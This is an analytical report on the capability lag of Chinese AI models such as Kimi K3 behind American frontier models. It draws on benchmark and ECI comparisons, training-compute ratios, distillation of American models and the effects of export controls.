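Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, a week after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol and five weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. Some observers concluded that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks and quoted Ryan Fedasiuk, who wrote that the model had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag.

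Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, in which a model completes a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. None tested cyber skills, long documents or advanced mathematics. Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, in early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

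An index from the company Artificial Analysis, which averages several tests of economically useful tasks, also suggested a short lag. Kimi K3's score fell between those of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which came out 1.6 and 1.2 months before it. scaling01 interpolated between the two and estimated a lag of 1.5 months. Lines fitted to the scores of each country's best models over time gave 2.9 months.

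Agentic and short coding tasks make up 58% of that index, and its designers set the weights by hand, so scaling01 treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers the ECI for general capability. scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for Kimi K3, which puts the model between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, or 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

Epoch AI has since published an official score for Kimi K3 of 157.3, with a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7. This is almost two points higher but falls between the same two American models, so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months still holds. Interpolating between those models gives a lag of 4.9 months instead of scaling01's 5.3. Epoch AI's trend line for the leading models passed 157.3 around 10 February 2026, which puts Kimi K3 about 5.1 months behind the trend. Across the score's 90% interval, that lag ranges from three to seven months.

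| Measure of Kimi K3's lag | Months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines for both countries | 2.9 |
| ECI, nearest American models (preliminary or official score) | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Official ECI against the American trend line | 5.1 |
| ECI, trend lines for both countries (preliminary score) | 6.1 |
| Forward-looking, from the launch of Claude Mythos Preview | 8.6 to 11 |

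The lag in the last row is a projection, counted from April 2026. The 11-month figure extrapolates the trend of all leading Chinese models. The trends for Moonshot and Zhipu alone are steeper and would reach Mythos Preview's estimated score in the last days of December 2026, after 8.6 and 8.8 months. In December, 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese equivalent "within months", so the lag behind Mythos Preview was already at least eight months.

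The best-supported estimate of Kimi K3's overall capability lag at release is about five months. The shorter estimates weight coding and agentic work so heavily that they reveal little about mathematics or cyber skills, where the model seems to have been weaker. A company that only wants a coding assistant could still reasonably consider Kimi K3 nearly level with the best models.

### Errors in the measured lag

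Developers may train their models to do well on the tests that outsiders use to compare them. Zhipu has a particular reason to do so, because high scores on public indices directly affect its share price, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article on Chinese developers. The article adds that Zhipu probably cares slightly more about these scores than OpenAI or Anthropic do. American companies advertise benchmark results too, so the practice distorts the measured lag only to the extent that Chinese companies gain more from it. V4 Pro's weak results on tests that DeepSeek couldn't see suggest that they may.

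Models come out at irregular intervals, and the measured lag grows by a day every day until the next Chinese advance. On 15 July 2026, China's best model on the ECI was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and the lag was between seven and eight months. A day later, Kimi K3 cut it to about five months. Measuring the lag whenever a strong Chinese model appears therefore gives a shorter average than measuring it on the first of every month.

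Epoch AI also revises its scores as it adds test results. In an edition from around May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro was 7.8 points ahead of Kimi K2.6. By September the gap was 10.7 points, though both models had been out since April. At 14 points a year, that revision adds two and a half months to the measured lag. Most of the changes that commentators have described as China catching up or falling behind are no larger than this.

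The same caution applies to the four-month average lag cited in the previous section for open-weight models since January 2026, which looks too short for general capability. Epoch AI puts these models' average deficit at eight points and compares it with the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. At 14 points a year, eight points is a lag of about seven months. On the September scores, the leading Chinese open-weight models released between January and April were roughly five to seven months behind at release.

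A lag measured by release dates leaves out the time American companies spend testing finished models. ChinaTalk's December 2026 article argues that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. The article therefore adds two months to the American lead, which would turn a lag of six to seven months into one of eight to nine.

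Mythos Preview provides a rough check. Scaling01 reports that Anthropic's staff had access to it from 24 February 2026 and estimates its ECI at 161. The first publicly released model to reach that score was GPT-5.5 Pro, on 23 April. This level of capability therefore arrived almost two months earlier if it is dated from Anthropic's internal use instead of GPT-5.5 Pro's release. This is only one case, and the version staff used in February may have been weaker than the one Anthropic later launched.

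The correction should also count only the difference between the two countries' release delays. Chinese companies test their models before release too, though more briefly, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights because of cybersecurity risks. Two months is a plausible estimate of the difference, but no one has measured it across many models.

Benchmarks usually measure how well a model performs but not what it costs to run. In scaling01's view, this hides part of the American lead, because Kimi K3 is very large and uses more text than American models to reason through a problem. The available price comparisons don't clearly support this. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task, while Claude Opus 5, which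 scored three points higher, cost $2.34. But American companies may charge higher margins, so prices are a poor guide to how much computing each model needs.

### Whether the lag is growing or shrinking

The table lists every Chinese model that set a national record on the ECI between July 2025 and August 2026, based on scores from Epoch AI's September 2026 edition. The shorter lag in each row is the time since an American model first scored higher, and the longer is the time since the last American record that the Chinese model beat.

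| Chinese model | Released | ECI | Lag at release (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.3 to 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 145.0 | 5.5 to 6.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7 to 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 7.5 to 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7 to 7.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 2026 | 149.4 | 7.8 to 9.7 |
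| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | 4.6 to 6.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0 to 6.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2 to 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

The lag roughly doubled in the second half of 2025, stayed long until March 2026 and then shortened again. The midpoints average 6.1 months for the first five models and 6.0 for the last five. China appears to be catching up rapidly if the series starts with Qwen 3.6 Plus, but falling behind if it ends there.

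Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, warned that the gap with the United States might be widening, at a time when new open-weight models were encouraging talk that China had caught up. *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026) reports that by 22 June 2026 he had told Elon Musk that China would have a model as good as Anthropic's best before the end of the year. The warning fits the lengthening lags of late 2025. The later prediction came just after GLM-5.2 had ranked well on the Artificial Analysis index, and Tang has an interest in how investors see his company.

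On the published evidence, his prediction had not come true by early December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 on the ECI, five points above Kimi K3, and Anthropic had since released stronger models. In November, Tom's Hardware put Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. It also said Alibaba's new Qwen 4 had disappointed some users.

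That 18-point gap is not directly comparable with the 3-point gap in August, when GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 and Claude Opus 5 scored 63. Artificial Analysis has since changed its tests, for example by adding one that tracks how often models make things up. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 13 points lower than its predecessor but is unlikely to be that much worse, so most of the fall in the Chinese score must come from the new tests. The American score rose despite them, which suggests that the leading models had made real progress. Converting the 18 points into months would require scores for older American models on the same version of the index.

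General estimates from December 2026 are close to the long-run average. ChinaTalk put China six to seven months behind before correcting for unreleased models, and 80,000 Hours said six and a half months. These estimates are probably not independent, since ChinaTalk relies largely on Epoch AI's work and 80,000 Hours may do the same. Qian notes that evaluations over the past year had consistently found Chinese models behind, despite frequent claims that they were catching up. The November limits on rented chips came too late to have much effect on any of the models behind these estimates.

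## Why the measured lag differs from the calculated one

In the autumn of 2025, the best Chinese models were 5 to 7 months behind on the ECI. Their training compute implies a lag of 7 to 21 months, depending on the models compared. Much of that range comes from speculative data and comparisons between poorly matched models. Even so, Chinese developers seem to have gotten two to four times as much from their compute as the formula predicts. The most likely main reason is that they trained on the outputs of American models.

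### Ratios for particular models

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, OpenAI 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and Alibaba 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen3-Max. It labels all three figures speculative. The estimates for two other Chinese models are firmer, at 4.2 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2 Thinking and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The calculated lags below again assume that the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year, and that methods improve threefold a year and spread immediately.

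| Models compared | R | Calculated lag | Measured lag of the Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max | 33 | 15 months | 5 to 7 months |
| GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max | 4.4 | 6.6 months | 5 to 7 months |
| Grok 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 119 | 21 months | 7 months |
| GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 16 | 12 months | 7 months |
| GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 17 | 13 months | 6 months |

Grok 4 is a poor stand-in for the American frontier because it used almost eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored 2.6 points lower. The formula assumes that the leader turns compute into capability at the usual rate. xAI was less efficient than that, so a comparison with Grok 4 makes Chinese developers look more efficient than they are. With GPT-5 as the leader, Qwen3-Max was about as far behind as its compute implies.

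The other two Chinese models did better than their compute implies. If a tenfold difference in compute corresponds to about 9 ECI points, a model with a sixteenth of GPT-5's compute should score about 11 points lower. Kimi K2 Thinking scored only 5 points lower, as if Moonshot had used four times as much compute. The model came out three months after GPT-5, and better methods would explain a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 over that time, leaving a factor of roughly 2.5 to 3.5 unexplained.

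Comparing whole companies gives a similar figure. IFP's estimate that American labs have 16 times as much compute implies a lag of 12 months, but general estimates in December 2026 put it at about six and a half months. To be only that far behind, Chinese labs would need to get almost four times as much out of their compute as the formula assumes.

Errors in the inputs could explain some of the difference. If GPT-5 took half as much compute as Epoch AI guesses, the calculated lag for Kimi K2 Thinking falls from 12 months to 9. The Chinese totals may also leave out undisclosed reinforcement learning. And if methods improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a 16-fold ratio implies a lag of 8.5 months, and the unexplained factor falls from almost four to about two.

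If new methods spread slowly, on the other hand, the discrepancy would be far larger. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 used only about three times as much training compute as GPT-4, which came out 29 months earlier, so compute grew 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with Qwen3-Max's compute, whose methods were as out of date as its capabilities, would be about three years behind. Chinese developers must therefore have learned most new methods, or found equivalents, within months.

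### Experiments that followers can skip

A developer spends most of its research compute on things other than the final training run. It tests ideas at small scale, generates training data and trains models it never releases. A follower that already knows which ideas work could skip much of this and put a larger share of its compute into the final run. The ratio between the two companies' largest runs would then be smaller than the ratio between their total compute.

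Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that share for OpenAI and two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu. The Chinese companies disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. To estimate the cost of their final runs, Denain and Wu divided the FLOP used for each released model by the speed the chips probably achieved, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. They matched each period's spending with models released one quarter later, because companies pay for the compute before a model comes out.

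| Company and period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Zhipu, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute but only 15 times as much on final runs. The formula converts those ratios into lags of 16 and 12 months. The ratio of OpenAI's spending to Zhipu's falls only from 23 to 18, which shortens the lag by about a month. Starting from total research compute would therefore overstate the lag by one to four months.

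MiniMax's result depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, the same as Zhipu's. That figure is somewhat too low, because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so a dollar of experiments buys fewer FLOP. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to show whether followers save on experiments.

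If exploration takes 90% of the leader's research compute, a follower that needed no exploration could do the same final run with a tenth of the leader's research compute. Neither Chinese company came close to eliminating exploration. Both used most of their research compute for work other than final runs, so they still had to work out how to do what they knew OpenAI had achieved.

Copying methods also helps the follower less than it seems to, because the leader can copy too. Epoch AI cites an economic study in which a 10% increase in research by firms working on similar technology raised a company's market value by 2 to 3%. Market value is a poor proxy for compute efficiency, but such a small effect gives little reason to expect copying alone to offset a tenfold deficit.

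### Learning from stronger models

Distillation favours the follower more clearly than copying does, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. American companies now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower that trains on the resulting model's answers gains some of what that model learned without repeating all the failed attempts.

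This can be added to the formula as a factor, s, by which distillation multiplies the follower's effective compute:

**L = (ln(R/s) + d ln a) / ln(ac)**

The table uses the 16-fold ratio between American and Chinese labs.

| Value of distillation (s) | Methods spread at once | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 12 months | 15 months |
| 2 | 9 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 7 months | 10 months |
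| 5 | 5 months | 8 months |

To explain a lag of six and a half months by itself, distillation would have to be worth a factor of almost four if methods spread immediately, or a factor of more than six if they took half a year to spread.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation is equivalent to training with several times as much compute, but less than ten times. DeepSeek trained some of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. On a set of mathematics problems, these distilled models matched others that had used orders of magnitude more pretraining compute, but on hard science questions the saving was only severalfold. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving.

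Distilled models can also look better than they are. People preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5 mini in only 56% of head-to-head comparisons, although GPT-5 mini scores 6 points lower on the ECI, which is about five months of progress at the recent pace. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that require broad knowledge. Smaller distilled models also perform worse than larger ones. On the AIME mathematics competition, R1 scored 80%, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 73% and one with 1.5 billion scored only 29%.

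Two other estimates are consistent with Epoch AI's but add only limited support, because IFP and Epoch AI both relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments and the third estimate's method isn't explained. IFP's figure of 6.5 months corresponds to a factor of about four. The third estimate appears in a Hindustan Times article that puts China's lag at three to six months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that this lag could almost double without distillation, which would make distillation worth three to six months, or a factor of two to four.

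The amount of text required is modest. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples came to about 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of V3's training data. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude models, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. Nathan Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training.

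How much Chinese companies have distilled is disputed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in violation of its terms. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American capabilities, according to a memo described by Taipei Times (2026). According to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*, China called the American claims "unfounded accusations" and described distillation as common industry practice.

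Outsiders can't check the companies' counts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by SCSP, a Washington think tank alarmed by the practice, describes the counts as unverified allegations. It also acknowledges that benchmark scores can't separate progress made in China from progress due to distillation. There is better evidence that distillation is widespread. For The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that the practice had spread from research into industry. But many of those projects aimed at small, cheap models for particular tasks, so they provide little evidence of how Moonshot or DeepSeek trains its best models.

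Anthropic goes further and says that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It has a commercial reason to believe this, but the independent estimates of several-fold savings make the claim plausible. Its claim that distillation at scale requires advanced chips is harder to support. Training a model with V3's 37 billion active parameters on one pass through 100 billion tokens takes about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, which six or seven H100s could perform in 100 days. Chips would matter more for reinforcement learning, which Epoch AI and Lambert think a developer still needs for its model to reason well in many settings.

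ByteDance offers a rough test of how a Chinese lab does without distillation. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not distil other companies' models, and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. He thought distillation could keep narrowing the gap but would make it hard to overtake the leaders. His account fits the idea that distillation shortens the lag by several months. However, Hindustan Times gives no figure for how far ByteDance fell behind, and its report relies on a Chinese technology blog's paraphrase of his remarks.

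The American companies' countermeasures may provide a better test. Anthropic reports that these have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it doubts that this will last. If distillation has shortened the lag by three to six months, models trained since the countermeasures began should be noticeably further behind. But Chinese developers have since turned to Google's models, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. A stable lag in 2027 could therefore mean either that distillation never mattered much or that the developers found another source.

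### Whether scarce compute slows discovery

Developers need compute to test new methods as well as to train models, so a shortage could slow China's own research. The most direct study of how much compute a discovery takes, Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), suggests that the effect is small. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining methods used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, including those carried over from earlier versions. For each method, he added up the FLOP used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it and recorded the total speed of the hardware.

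Many discoveries took surprisingly little compute. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 running at 40% of its rated speed could perform in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 methods took almost no compute, because they do the same mathematics faster and researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some of these still required many chips at once. Developing ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory among chips, required hardware with the combined speed of about 50 H100s.

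Barnett then estimated that researchers could still have developed about half of the methods with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with no more hardware than eight H100s. He concluded that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

But the requirements are rising. Among methods that took more than a negligible amount of compute, the FLOP used grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval: 1.9 to 3.4), while hardware speed grew 2.1-fold. If these trends continue, a typical new method in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, or about a month on the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. DeepSeek, with the 20,000 chips reported in mid-2026, could run 20 such projects at once, while an American rival with 16 times as much compute could run 320. At that scale, the shortage limits how many ideas a Chinese company can test, but doesn't stop it from testing a particular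 one.

Barnett could count only published experiments, so his totals also leave out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. He did not cover methods that companies keep secret, or reinforcement learning and other training after the initial stage. The omitted amounts may be very large. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research compute other than final runs, while 28 hours on an H100 costs about $60. The AI Futures Project adds that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff, which suggests that OpenAI regards chips as the tighter limit on research.

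A shortage could also matter if the most valuable methods work only in large training runs. Sanderson and colleagues estimated that a developer would have needed 20 to 50 times as much compute to get the same performance without the transformer, and 7 to 11 times as much without mixture of experts. They classified both methods as most useful at large scale. Methods that help at any scale gave smaller gains, such as a factor of 1.7 for rotary position embedding, a way of encoding word order.

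Their small-scale experiments only partly support this. The table shows how many fewer training steps models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters needed to reach a given prediction error with each method.

| Method | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (relates each token to only some earlier ones) | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.7 | 0.93 |
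| Layer normalisation (stabilises training) | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Rotary position embedding | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Three methods supposed to help at any scale, combined | 3.5 | 1.8 |

A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient. Neither method classified as dependent on scale helped even the larger model, and the combined gain from the methods that should help equally at any scale fell by half when the model roughly doubled in size. The researchers also left out mixture of experts, the method that matters most for comparing DeepSeek with its rivals.

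Even if Sanderson and colleagues' classification is right, leading Chinese developers already have enough compute to benefit from the large-scale methods. The classification places the greatest benefits of mixture of experts in training runs above 10²³ FLOP, and DeepSeek used more than 30 times that much compute to train V3. A country limited to a few hundred chips would be in a very different position.

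Slower discovery of new methods in China wouldn't necessarily lengthen its lag by much, because its developers can also use American methods once they spread. But it would make it harder for China to take the lead, because that requires methods the leader doesn't have. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed reasoning models and modern transformer-based language models. It also thinks American companies probably employ the best researchers, partly because junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices.

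### Fewer models, users and experiments

In the RAND commentary where he expected Chinese models to catch up in 2025, Heim compared compute with factory equipment to explain why a country can have far less of it and still be close behind. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make as many units, develop as many new products or spread its fixed costs as widely. By his estimate, the United States had 77% of the world's AI compute and China had 12%. He argued that China could still give its most important projects enough compute, but would have fewer leading companies, train fewer models at once and serve fewer users.

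China's total supply of AI chips didn't prevent it from training a much larger model than Qwen3-Max. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 146,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% of their rated speed. That is a lot for one company but only 5% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025. On the same assumptions, Qwen3-Max would take about 4,400 H100s, or less than 0.2%. But China's chips were divided among many companies and sites, and the companies also needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

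If Heim is right, comparing the two countries' best models understates the effect of the deficit. He suggested thinking of AI systems as employees. With roughly ten times as much compute, the United States could put ten times as many of them to work, including in AI research. Kimi K3 provides some evidence for this. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the model has to run on advanced chips that come almost entirely from American companies, and that Moonshot charges more for it than Anthropic and OpenAI charge for some versions of their flagship models. But other Chinese models are cheaper than American ones of similar ability, so price alone doesn't show that all Chinese developers struggle to serve customers.

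A chip shortage eventually affects a company's best model too, because turning customers away loses revenue that could have bought more chips. Epoch AI also expects American companies to run more copies of their best models as research assistants, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute ratio stayed the same. In April 2026, it considered this benefit noticeable but not decisive. Larger training clusters would also make it harder for China to keep up. By Heim's estimate, matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, with more electricity and harder engineering.

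### How much of the lag comes from export controls

China would probably have less AI compute than the United States even without export controls, because its companies spend much less on chips. The AI Futures Project's 2025 estimates include a fourfold gap in spending and a 60% price premium caused by the controls. The table converts each of these into a lag, and the two lags can be added together because lag depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio.

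| Source of the deficit | Factor | Methods spread at once | Methods as old as capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower spending | 4 | 6 months | 10 months |
| Higher prices due to the controls | 1.6 | 2 months | 3.5 months |
| Both | 6.4 | 8 months | 14 months |

If Chinese companies kept spending the same amount, removing the price premium would shorten the lag by about two to four months, a quarter of the lag these figures imply. Distillation doesn't change this result, because it shortens the lag by the same number of months with or without the premium. Anthropic is therefore right that a short measured lag doesn't prove the controls ineffective.

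Chinese companies may be spending less partly because they can't buy the chips they want, so the assumption of fixed spending is doubtful. If ending the controls also led them to double their spending, the lag would shrink by five to nine months. But they also have less revenue and investment than their American rivals, so they might not spend much more.

IFP's projections avoid the assumption by counting chips rather than money. The earlier calculation, in which sales of the B30A chip shorten the lag by nine months, starts from a ratio of 31, which assumes no smuggling. It therefore treats smuggled chips as if the controls had kept them out. With the ratio of 11.7, which allows for smuggling, the sales would shorten the lag by about five months.

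A calculation based on the price premium misses other effects too. It assumes Chinese companies can buy any amount of compute if they pay enough, but no premium would get them 100,000 of Nvidia's newest chips in one legal data centre. It also holds American compute fixed, although chips Nvidia sold to China might otherwise have gone to American customers. Both omissions make the controls look less effective than they are.

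Smuggled chips and rented compute also complicate the calculation. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes both as ways China has tried to overcome a large and growing compute deficit caused by the controls. If the controls ended, legal purchases would partly replace this compute, so China's total would rise by less than its new imports.

The 60% estimate may also be out of date. The AI Futures Project noted in 2025 that a Huawei system needed about twice as much silicon and memory as Nvidia's to perform as well, even with parts from Taiwan and South Korea, and it expected the disadvantage to grow if Huawei had to rely on Chinese parts. Epoch AI's 2026 estimates suggest this is happening with memory. If compute now cost Chinese companies three times as much as it would without the controls, removing that premium would shorten the lag by five to eight months.

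Some of the restriction comes from Beijing. American policy allowed the sale of the H200s that Beijing was holding back in Hong Kong, so any lag their absence causes is Beijing's choice. But Beijing might be less determined to replace foreign chips if Washington had never restricted them, and no estimate of the price premium can settle how much of that choice to attribute to the controls.
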